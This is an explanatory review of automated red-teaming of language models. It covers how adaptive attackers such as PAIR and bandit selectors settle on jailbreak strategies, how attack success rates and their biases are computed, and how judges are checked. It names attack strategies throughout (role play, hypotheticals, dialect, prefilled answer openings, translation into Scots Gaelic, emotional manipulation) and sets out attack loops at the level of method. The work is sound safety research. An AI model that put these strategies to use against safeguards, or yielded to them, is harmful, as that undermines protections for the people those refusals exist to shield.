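# Which attack strategies automated red-teamers come to prefer against language models, and how their success is measured

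## How an automated attacker works and adapts

Automated red-teaming uses a program to find prompts that make a language model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The program that writes or selects the prompts is the attacker, and the model under attack is the target. The judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. It may be a list of words, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), another language model or a person. Many attackers are adaptive, meaning that each result affects what they try next, so over hundreds or thousands of attempts they come to use some ways of asking more than others.

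The target is normally an instruction-tuned model. A language model is first trained only to continue text plausibly. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with suitable answers, and often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They train it to refuse harmful requests in the same way. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three universities built training data for this purpose. They had GPT-4 write harmful requests in 13 risk categories and GPT-3.5 write refusals that stayed as helpful as possible, for instance by suggesting a harmless alternative. They also included innocent requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, so that the trained model would not refuse those too.

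A model learns to refuse from examples, so it may not refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues' (2023) explanation that a model's safety training generalises less widely than its abilities do, and that its training objectives compete with one another.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red-teaming as looking for these gaps by probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. The Anthropic study recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each worker held a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns, picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. The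 researchers then used the choices between answers to train safer models. Pay depended on the number of conversations, and some workers settled on a fill-in-the-blank template for eliciting insults that let them produce attempts with little thought. Manual red-teaming was also expensive, and models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Perez and colleagues had already published an alternative, in which a language model replaced the crowdworkers and could learn from a reward. Most attackers since then have also used a language model to write the prompts.

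### The attack loop

Prompts can differ in their request, strategy and phrasing. Suppose a restaurant's chat assistant has been told not to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. The request is for that recipe. A customer can ask for it outright, ask for a story in which a cook makes the sauce, or ask in broad dialect, and each of these is a strategy. Two stories, one set in a ship's galley and the other at a wedding, use the same strategy with different phrasing. If the customer asks for the bread recipe instead, the request changes, but the strategy can stay the same. An experimenter who gets the bread recipe with a story but fails to get the sauce recipe with dialect has learned little about either strategy, because the bread recipe may have been easier to get.

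*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full loop as an algorithm. It begins with a store of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 strategies. For each attempt, the program randomly draws 500 combinations of one request and one or more strategies. A small neural network, the selector, predicts how well each combination will do, and the program puts the one with the best prediction into a standard set of instructions. The attacker, a language model, follows those instructions to write a prompt, and the target answers it. The judge reads both and returns a score, which the program uses to correct the selector's predictions before the next attempt. The main experiments repeat this 10,000 times for each target. In the restaurant example, one pass would start with "sauce recipe, as a story". The attacker would write the story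 prompt, the target would answer it, and the judge would decide whether the answer contains the recipe. The program would then slightly raise or lower the selector's prediction for stories.

An attack can fail even when the target doesn't refuse, because an attacker that disguises a request may end up asking for something harmless. *WildTeaming at Scale* therefore puts two filters between attacker and target. One discards prompts that have drifted from the original request, and the other discards prompts that have become too mild to pose a risk. In a test against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the filters kept the success rate unchanged at 95.1% and cut the average number of tries needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46.

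### How attackers adapt

An attacker can adapt within a conversation. PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, is the standard example. The attacker model writes a prompt, receives the judge's verdict on the target's answer, and revises the prompt until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change, so what it learns is held only in the text of the conversation and is lost when it starts on the next request. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise describes PAIR and a close relative, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, as working on one task at a time rather than searching across many styles and risks.

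PAIR doesn't choose its strategies from a fixed list, so finding out which ones it prefers requires reading its prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 to analyze 400 PAIR prompts and found 1,854 uses of a strategy, or 4.64 per prompt, which fell into 162 groups. PAIR's most common strategy was to supply the opening words of the desired answer. The analysis doesn't show why PAIR favors this strategy. The targets' answers may have encouraged it, or the attacker may have favored it from the start.

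In another kind of attacker, the model that writes the prompts again stays fixed, while a separate selector learns across attempts which instructions to give it. The selector is usually a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and divides its attempts between the best option so far and options it has hardly tried. Zymet and colleagues use a selector that has just 2,201 weights when it combines one request with one strategy. For each candidate combination, it keeps an estimated reward μ and a variance σ², which is large when it has tried few similar candidates. It then draws a random number from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²) for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest draw. An unfamiliar combination can therefore win despite a mediocre estimate, but as evidence accumulates, σ² shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on μ.

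Every choice is logged, so the attacker's preference for a strategy can be measured by the strategy's selection share, the fraction of attempts in which the selector picked it. Ziakas and colleagues report this share for ten strategies. One of their bandits used hypothetical questions in 75.7% of its attempts against Llama-3.1-8B.

Counts of how often an attacker uses each strategy can misrepresent its preferences. Logs record the strategies the attacker was told to use, and according to a footnote in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the attacker model sometimes skips one that does not suit the request. The strength of a preference also depends on how the experimenters set the selector. Zymet and colleagues run two versions against each target, and the one with the smaller variance setting settles on its preferred strategies much sooner. In other systems, a strategy's share of the attempts does not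 reflect preference at all. The attack in *WildTeaming at Scale* draws its strategies at random, except for the supplied opening words, which the researchers put into every prompt of their main experiments to stay competitive with PAIR. The search in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) favours the combinations of strategy and request type where it has done worst so far, so a high share there is a sign of difficulty.

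The remaining way to adapt is training that changes the attacker's weights. The attacker writes several prompts, each gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the method that Ziakas and colleagues use, the attacker writes eight prompts at a time, and each prompt's adjustment depends on its reward minus the average for the eight. If two prompts get a reward of 1 and six get 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. The attacker then becomes more likely to write prompts like the two successes. Over many repetitions, this can narrow an attacker to one or a few strategies, which is called strategy collapse. The resulting preference is stored in the weights and not recorded in any log, so researchers have to sample prompts from the trained attacker and label them, as they do with PAIR.

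Some systems combine these methods, and the two kinds of evidence then bear on different questions. Ziakas and colleagues train ten small add-ons to an attacker model, one for each strategy, and use a bandit algorithm to choose among them during the attack. The training reward depends only on whether a classifier rates the prompt itself as unsafe. Because the target isn't involved in training, the phrasing each add-on tends to produce is not evidence about any particular target. How often the algorithm chooses each add-on may still provide such evidence, since it adjusts its choices to the target's answers.

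### Where the strategy labels come from

Researchers need a list of names to count strategies or label prompts, and much of the research borrows one of two lists. The shorter comes from Samvelyan and colleagues, who chose ten "attack styles" before their search began: five that alter the wording (slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, misspellings and word play), three that set a scene (role play, hypotheticals and historical scenarios) and two that put pressure on the target (emotional manipulation and authority manipulation). They crossed these with ten request types, such as fraud and scams, self-harm and terrorism, to make a grid of a hundred squares. The program keeps the most effective prompt it has found for each square. To find a better one, a language model rewrites a prompt from elsewhere in the grid to fit the square's request type, then its style. The judge compares the target's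 answers to the new prompt and the square's current prompt, and keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

Each prompt in this grid is labeled with the style that the rewriting model was told to use. No classifier checks whether the prompt fits its label, partly because the researchers considered such a check unreliable. They also acknowledge that a prompt can fit more than one category. They normally discard a rewritten prompt that is too similar to its source. When they removed this filter in one experiment, the search put nearly the same effective prompts into many squares. The share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, and a score for the overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, success rates for different styles would partly measure the same prompt under different labels.

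*WildTeaming at Scale* built the longer list from real conversations. The researchers searched two large public collections of chatbot logs for prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, and found about 16,850. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 strategies, which they call tactics. GPT-4 then labeled the whole set with those 35 and any others it found, producing 105,438 mentions, about six per prompt. Many had very different names but the same definition, so the researchers grouped them by similarity of definition into 5,688 clusters. Zymet and colleagues, working from the released data, report 13,311 tactics. Neither number is a definitive count of strategies, because a stricter or looser similarity threshold would change the total.

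The labels overlap here as well. A cluster for role play as a rule-breaking character also includes threats to the model's existence, which someone else might classify as emotional manipulation. Other entries mix the strategy with the content requested. Role play as a sexual character implies a particular kind of content, and one of the 35 original tactics is to ask for something rare. If an attacker came to prefer that tactic, the finding would be about what it asked for rather than how it asked.

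An attacker that chooses strategies from a list can only prefer those on it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses the ten styles of 2024 and adds gibberish and code. An attacker limited to the original ten could not have come to prefer code, however well it worked. The longer list still omits strategies that spread a request over several turns, each a little bolder than the last, because the paper uses prompts only from single-turn conversations. The crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues had been free to try such strategies in 2022.

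## How a success rate is computed for each strategy

A strategy's attack success rate (ASR) is the number of trials in which it succeeded divided by the number of trials in which the attacker used it. If an attacker sends 40 story prompts to the restaurant's assistant and the judge finds the recipe in 10 of the answers, stories have an ASR of 25%.

This figure counts each prompt and its answer as one trial. Suppose the 40 prompts covered eight recipes, with five stories for each, and all ten successes came from four of those recipes. If each recipe requested is one trial, and one success is enough, the same log gives four out of eight, or 50%. A whole conversation can also count as one trial, in which case an attacker that gets the recipe on the fifth turn has one success in one trial rather than one in five.

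Published success rates are commonly a fraction of requests, not of answers. The formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) counts a request as a success if any of up to K answers passes the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that work rather than the share of requests.

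### Several attempts at each request

A rate that counts requests rises when the attacker gets more attempts. ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of p = 0.01, where making 90 attempts raises the success rate to about 60% even though no single attempt is more effective.

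The formula assumes that all requests are equally hard. A second strategy might succeed with probability 0.2 on half of the requests and never on the other half. Its single-attempt rate is also 10%, but its ASR@10 is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or 45%, because extra attempts don't help on requests where it never succeeds. So ASR@10 can't be calculated from ASR@1 alone. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as an unknown that varies, and models it with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

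*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule: a request counts as a success only if all k attempts succeed, so rates fall as k rises. With two attempts, the first strategy scores 1% and the second 2%, which puts the second ahead even though it was behind on ASR@10.

Many attackers stop working on a request once they succeed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allows five attempts per case and reports both the share of cases that succeed within them and the average number of attempts, counting each failed case as five. Stopping early saves queries but distorts the success rate per attempt. With a limit of ten, the second strategy spends an average of 4.5 attempts on each request it can succeed on and all ten on each request it can't. Dividing its total successes by its total attempts gives 6.2% instead of 10%.

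| Measure | Succeeds on every request with probability 0.1 | Succeeds on half with probability 0.2, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 65% | 45% |
| Two successes in two attempts | 1% | 2% |
| Average attempts, stopping at a success or after ten | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| All successes over all attempts, with the same stopping rule | 10% | 6.2% |

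Computing a rate for each request and then averaging those rates errs in the other direction. A request that succeeds on the first attempt counts as 100%, one that succeeds on the second counts as 50%, and so on. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that with no limit on attempts, the expected average is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true success rate. If the true rate is 10%, the expected average is about 26%.

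Researchers can avoid both problems by running a fixed number of attempts and storing every result. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula. If M stored attempts at a request include b successes, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is 1 − C(M − b, N)/C(M, N), where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. Two successes in ten stored attempts give an ASR@3 of 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The formula describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If a target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt ten times gives ten copies of one result.

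Some comparisons give one method more attempts than another. In its main results, *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) counts a request as a success for its own methods if any of five randomized trials works, while methods with no random element get one trial. The average success rate per trial is still substantial, so the extra attempts don't fully explain the high rates. Methods given the same number of attempts can still require different amounts of computation, since some use additional models or produce longer answers.

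### Repeating a single prompt

Two prompts that use the same strategy may differ greatly in how well they work. The target's output is also partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Running each prompt only once mixes these two sources of variation.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one, word for word, 50 times against a simulated application, with an empty chat history. GPT-4o also served as the target and the judge. The success rate over the 50 runs estimates an attack's probability of success on any one run, which they call its discoverability. Many of the attacks had rates near zero, and a smaller group succeeded much more often.

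The average of these 384 rates estimates the same quantity as the ordinary single-attempt ASR, but their spread also shows how success varies between prompts. An attacker whose prompts each work one time in ten has the same ASR as an attacker for whom one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do. Only the second attacker has found a prompt that someone could reuse with confidence. Freenor and colleagues compare attackers rather than strategies, but a researcher could make the same calculation for the prompts of one strategy.

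They chose 384 attacks because that number keeps the margin of error for a proportion within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Running each attack 384 times would have taken 147,456 runs, so they ran each one 50 times, for a total of 19,200 runs, and report that the estimates had stabilized by then. Each attack's measured rate is still fairly rough, since 25 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from 37% to 63%.

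One experiment tested whether success rates measured over repeated runs help improve an attacker. A model was given pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, and it used the contrasts to improve the attacker's instructions. The average success rate rose more than it did when the pairs were chosen from single runs. A single run often mislabels an attack, since a prompt with a 10% success rate will look like a success one time in ten. The experiment used one model in every role, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other targets. Each repeat also uses up an attempt that could have tested a new phrasing.

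### How much evidence stands behind a rate

An adaptive attacker spends most of its attempts on strategies that have worked, so it produces much more evidence about some strategies than others. It might record 60 successes in 100 attempts for role play and 3 in 5 for dialect. Both rates are 60%, but the second is far less certain.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate r in n trials, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

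[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 50 to 69% for role play and 23 to 88% for dialect. Dialect might therefore fail three times out of four, or it might be the best strategy the attacker has.

Many evaluations use a simpler interval that assumes the observed rate follows a normal curve around the true one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this usually makes the error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. If a strategy fails all five of its attempts, the simpler formula gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 43%. An adaptive attacker may well abandon a strategy after five failures, so the strategies at the bottom of a ranking often have the least evidence behind them.

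A hundred trials are too few to distinguish strategies with similar success rates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson confidence intervals for attacks on models that accept both images and text, with 100 trials per target. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper's own method succeeded 70% of the time and the stronger of two existing methods 20%, and their intervals were far apart. On Gemini-3.5-Flash, the two methods succeeded 85% and 84% of the time. The paper advises caution about that difference because the interval for the 85% rate runs from 77% to 91%.

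The Wilson formula also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated attempts at one request usually aren't. In the extreme case, 60 successes in 100 trials could come from ten requests with ten attempts each, where the strategy always works on six requests and never on the other four. The evidence is then no better than 6 successes in 10, with an interval of 31 to 83%. Where several attacks share a task, *PACE* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents that use tools, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks at random, with all their attacks, and using the variation between samples to measure the uncertainty.

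### Bias from adaptive sampling

The success rates logged by an adaptive attacker also tend to be too low, because the attacker drops strategies that start with bad luck before further trials can correct their averages. It keeps using strategies that start with good luck, so their averages fall back toward the true rate.

In the smallest example, two strategies, A and B, each work half the time. The attacker tries each once and gives a third attempt to whichever did better, choosing A if they tie. Half the time, A's first attempt succeeds, so A gets the third attempt and its expected average is 75%. A quarter of the time, both first attempts fail, so A gets another attempt and its expected average is 25%. In the remaining quarter, A fails and B succeeds, so A stays at 0%. A's expected average is therefore 0.5 × 75% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 44%, although its true rate is 50%. B's expected average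 is also about 44%.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that a strategy's average result is biased downward under two conditions. First, other things being equal, a higher average so far never makes the attacker less likely to choose a strategy. Second, when the attacker passes over a strategy, that strategy's past results don't affect which of the others it chooses. Common bandit algorithms satisfy both conditions. In simulations, the bias was usually largest early on. With a good bandit algorithm, the average for the best option soon approached its true value, but the averages for weaker options could remain too low.

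The proof doesn't cover the selector of Zymet and colleagues, which violates the second condition. That selector uses a single network for all combinations, so a result for one strategy can change its predictions for the others.

Shin and colleagues raise a different objection, that the result applies to a strategy and a measurement time both fixed in advance, whereas people who analyze a log often look at the strategy that came out best. Selecting a strategy this way pushes its estimate upward. If an experimenter tries ten strategies 20 times each, and all ten have a true rate of 30%, the highest observed rate will be about 46% on average. Stopping an experiment because results look good has a similar effect. Shin and colleagues conclude that the combined bias can be upward or downward, and prove that for one well-known bandit algorithm the estimate for the apparent winner is too high.

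The usual correction for adaptive sampling divides each result by the probability with which the attacker was going to choose that strategy at that moment. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this method, inverse propensity weighting, as standard for adaptive designs. The estimated rate for a strategy s is

(1/T) Σ Yₜ/eₜ,

where T is the total number of attempts with all strategies, the sum covers the attempts that used s, Yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and eₜ is the probability of choosing s on attempt t.

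For example, suppose an attacker chooses dialect with probability 0.5 during its first 100 attempts and 0.1 during the next 100. Dialect succeeds in 15 of 50 trials in the first period and 4 of 10 in the second. The plain average is 19 out of 60, or 32%. The weighted estimate is (15/0.5 + 4/0.1)/200, or 35%, halfway between the first period's 30% and the second's 40%. The weighting corrects for the attacker choosing dialect less often in the second period.

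The weighted estimate has much greater random error than the plain average. One more success in the second period would raise the plain average by less than two points, but the weighted estimate by five. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate was between 2.4 and 4 times that of the plain average. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that weighted estimates can produce extreme values more often than a normal curve predicts, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The paper proposes a second set of weights to control the influence of attempts with a very low selection probability. These weights restore valid intervals in long experiments, provided the attacker keeps trying every strategy. If the attacker abandoned a strategy after a handful of trials, no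 weighting can recover its success rate.

Weighting also requires the selection probabilities. Some bandits always pick the option with the highest score, so there is no probability to divide by. The selector of Zymet and colleagues makes random draws and picks the highest, without calculating how likely that choice was. A researcher would have to reconstruct the probability by repeating the draws with the network as it stood at each attempt. The system also never reuses a combination of request and strategy that has succeeded. A strategy's later trials therefore fall on different combinations from its earlier ones, and its success rate may change during the experiment.

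Nie and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy: run each chosen option twice, use one result to guide the next choice, and keep the other for estimation. The average of the results kept for estimation is unbiased. For the same total number of trials, its mean squared error was 1 to 35% higher than that of the plain average, a much smaller increase than with weighting. They favor a third method, which explicitly models the selection process. It had the lowest error, but it requires knowing the exact selection rule and adding randomness to the choices.

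### An uneven mix of requests

An adaptive attacker may keep asking for the bread recipe with stories and leave the better-guarded sauce recipe to other strategies, which makes stories look better than they are. In this example, each strategy gets 100 trials:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Strategy B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

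B does better on both easy and hard requests, yet A's overall rate is much higher because 80 of A's 100 trials were easy and 80 of B's were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. More trials wouldn't help if the attacker kept the same mix of easy and hard requests for each strategy. A confidence interval wouldn't help either, because it accounts for chance but not for the difference in difficulty.

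Comparing the strategies on the same mix of requests fixes this. With half easy and half hard requests, A would score 30% and B 37.5%. B scores higher on any mix in this example, but if A were better on easy requests and B on hard ones, the ranking would depend on the mix. In a real experiment, these counts would also be too small to show that B is better, because the intervals for easy requests, 39 to 61% for A and 39 to 78% for B, overlap almost completely.

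Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers often compare success rates across risk areas, such as crime and adult content, without any way of matching how hard the requests are. They liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison makes more sense when the requests represent what people actually ask a deployed system. The rates then show how often the system complies with each kind of request in practice, but not whether it is inherently weaker against one of them.

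### Selection share and success rate

A strategy's selection share shows how often the attacker used it, not how often it worked. To get the attacker's overall success rate, multiply each strategy's share by its success rate and add the results. If role play works 60% of the time and dialect 10%, an attacker that uses them equally has an overall rate of 35%. If it later uses role play 90% of the time, its overall rate rises to 55%, although neither strategy has improved. Zymet and colleagues plot an average over the last 200 attempts, which can rise solely because the attacker uses its more successful strategies more often.

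A strategy can also receive a large share of attempts without having a large advantage. A bandit that aims for the highest success rate will eventually give most of its attempts to a strategy that works 60% of the time, even if the next best works 55% of the time. Hadad and colleagues note that when several strategies are equally good, a bandit may settle on one by chance early in the experiment and give it the vast majority of attempts. Running the experiment several times shows whether the preference is stable. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does something similar, running its adaptive methods with five different orders of requests and clearing what they have learned before each one. A small share is also ambiguous, because the attacker may have tested the strategy thoroughly and found it weak, or given up on it after a few unlucky trials.

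### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. They set two requirements for comparing two rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients it had.

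The main example given by Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival called GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and the study counted one answer per request. Huang's method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the target chooses its words. It collected 392 answers per request and used a separate scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest instead testing 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search.

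They also repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests and 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. At more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and those small chances add up over 49 attempts.

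Repeating a plain request may work almost as well as an elaborate attack. In a 2024 comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues, the best had a success rate of 88% against Llama 2 7B, with about 50 attempts per request, and most were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the same model 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a strategy's ASR@50 means little without the ASR@50 of the plain request, since the strategy may have contributed almost nothing.

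Papers also name these measures inconsistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Luck can also inflate the best template's rate if researchers chose that template using the same requests on which they report the rate.

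Whether a success rate is valid depends partly on the requests. One of the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues treated as harmful was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any reasonable reading of the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A strategy tested on such requests can have a high success rate without getting past any safeguard. The judge is the other source of error. Using the same judge for every strategy doesn't make the comparison fair if its mistakes favor one of them.

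These requirements apply to comparisons of rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming instead aims to find examples of harmful behavior. One confirmed success proves that a target can fail, whatever the denominator.

### What a study needs to report

A usable success rate for a strategy requires the number of successes, the number of trials, and a definition of a trial. If a trial is a request, readers also need to know how many attempts were allowed, what the stopping rule was, and whether each attempt used a new prompt or repeated an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. Researchers often can't fix such problems afterwards unless they kept detailed logs.

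For an adaptive attacker, the log should record each attempt's request, strategy, prompt, answer and verdict, along with the probability of choosing that strategy. A table of strategies against request types would show whether the strategies were tried on different mixes of requests, and uncertainty intervals that account for repeated attempts at the same request would show which differences are too small to trust. The most direct solution is to run a second test after the adaptive run, giving every strategy and the plain request the same number of new attempts on the same requests. This removes the bias from adaptive sampling and tests rarely chosen strategies as thoroughly as the others, but it requires extra queries.

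Studies should count failed runs separately from unsuccessful attacks. Otherwise, a strategy that produces long prompts could look weak because the target often timed out. *PACE* reports timeouts and malformed results as a separate rate and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%. Studies should also report the judge's error rate for each strategy. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), uncertainty about the judge's verdicts depended mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the target model.

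## Checks of the judges that decide what counts as success

The success rates discussed so far rest on the assumption that the judge's verdicts are correct. Judging the same answer with a word list, a classifier, a language model or a person can produce different verdicts, sometimes because a judge is wrong and sometimes because the judges use different definitions of success.

### Four kinds of judge

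The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This is fast and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it doesn't test whether the answer contains anything harmful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model answered with a warning to keep detergent away from children, and the judge counted this as a success because the warning contained no stock refusal phrase. An answer that opens with an apology and then complies is also judged wrongly, because it counts as a failure.

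A trained classifier learns from labeled examples how to judge an answer. Llama Guard checks both prompts and answers against a set of safety policies. The HarmBench classifier, trained from Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behavior and decides whether the answer is an instance of it. The difference between detecting harmful content and detecting a fulfilled request matters because, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, an answer can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can use neutral language.

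A general language model can also act as judge if it is given the request, the answer and a rubric (written scoring instructions). It can consider whether the answer fulfills the request, but it may wrongly accept an answer that is only on a related topic. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a language model judged an attack successful even though the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices and the answer explained how to investigate a break-in to one's own wallet. The verdict also depends on the judge model. With the same instructions, the success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% across three judge models.

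Researchers usually test other judges against human raters, who also need a definition of success. Researchers may ask them how useful an answer would be to an attacker, or only whether the target complied. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. Raters also disagree with one another. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on only 76% of 288 answers, while a language model agreed with each of them on 81 to 82%. When raters disagree this much, some of the apparent errors of the judge being tested are the raters' errors.

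### Answers that comply but are useless

A published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce it, they found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They built a rubric that gives no credit for such answers:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

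A refusal scores 0. For any other answer, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. An answer rated 3 and 5 scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. A compliant answer with the lowest rating on both also scores 0.

To test the rubric, five people rated 1,361 answers that four targets gave to 17 kinds of attack. One target, Dolphin, had no safety training, which ensured the sample contained enough harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a word list overstated the average human score by 0.48, while the rubric, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, overstated it by 0.01. The researchers also ranked the attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo by effectiveness. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for the rubric, 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier and −0.39 for the word list, which tended to rank less effective attacks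 higher. The raters and the rubric both defined success as usefulness to the attacker, which gave the rubric some advantage over judges built for other purposes.

Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks that make a model more willing to answer also make it less able to answer well. They tested this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model that already answers harmful requests, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The attacks that had reduced refusals most in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, as well as GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that relies on a word list misses this loss of quality because it only detects whether the model refused.

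*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested the translation attack with 50 requests on each of three open models. The attack succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases according to a word list, 94 according to a classifier, and 4 according to a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

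### Agreement with human labels

Mu compared six published judges on two human-labeled collections, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small language models on a collection made to validate that classifier. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a smaller check of Llama Guard 3, the judge used for its own results.

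| Study | Sample | Judge | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 answers, including refusals | JADES | 92.3% | Accepts 5.8% of failures |
| Mu | 330 answers, no refusals | JADES | 95.2% | Accepts 3.9% of failures |
| Mu | 330 answers, no refusals | JailbreakBench's language model judge | 85.5% | 35% of its successes are false |
| Gao | 596 answers | HarmBench classifier | 90.1% | 17% of its successes are false |
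| Gao | 596 answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | Misses 83% of successes |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 answers | Llama Guard 3 | 94.8% | Five false successes, none missed |

Agreement percentages depend heavily on the share of successes in the sample. Only 73 of Mu's 330 answers were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the raters 78% of the time. Mistakes can also cancel out in the success rate. The published figures for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it was wrong about 48 answers, accepting 30 failures and rejecting 18 successes. Yet its verdicts would have given a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%.

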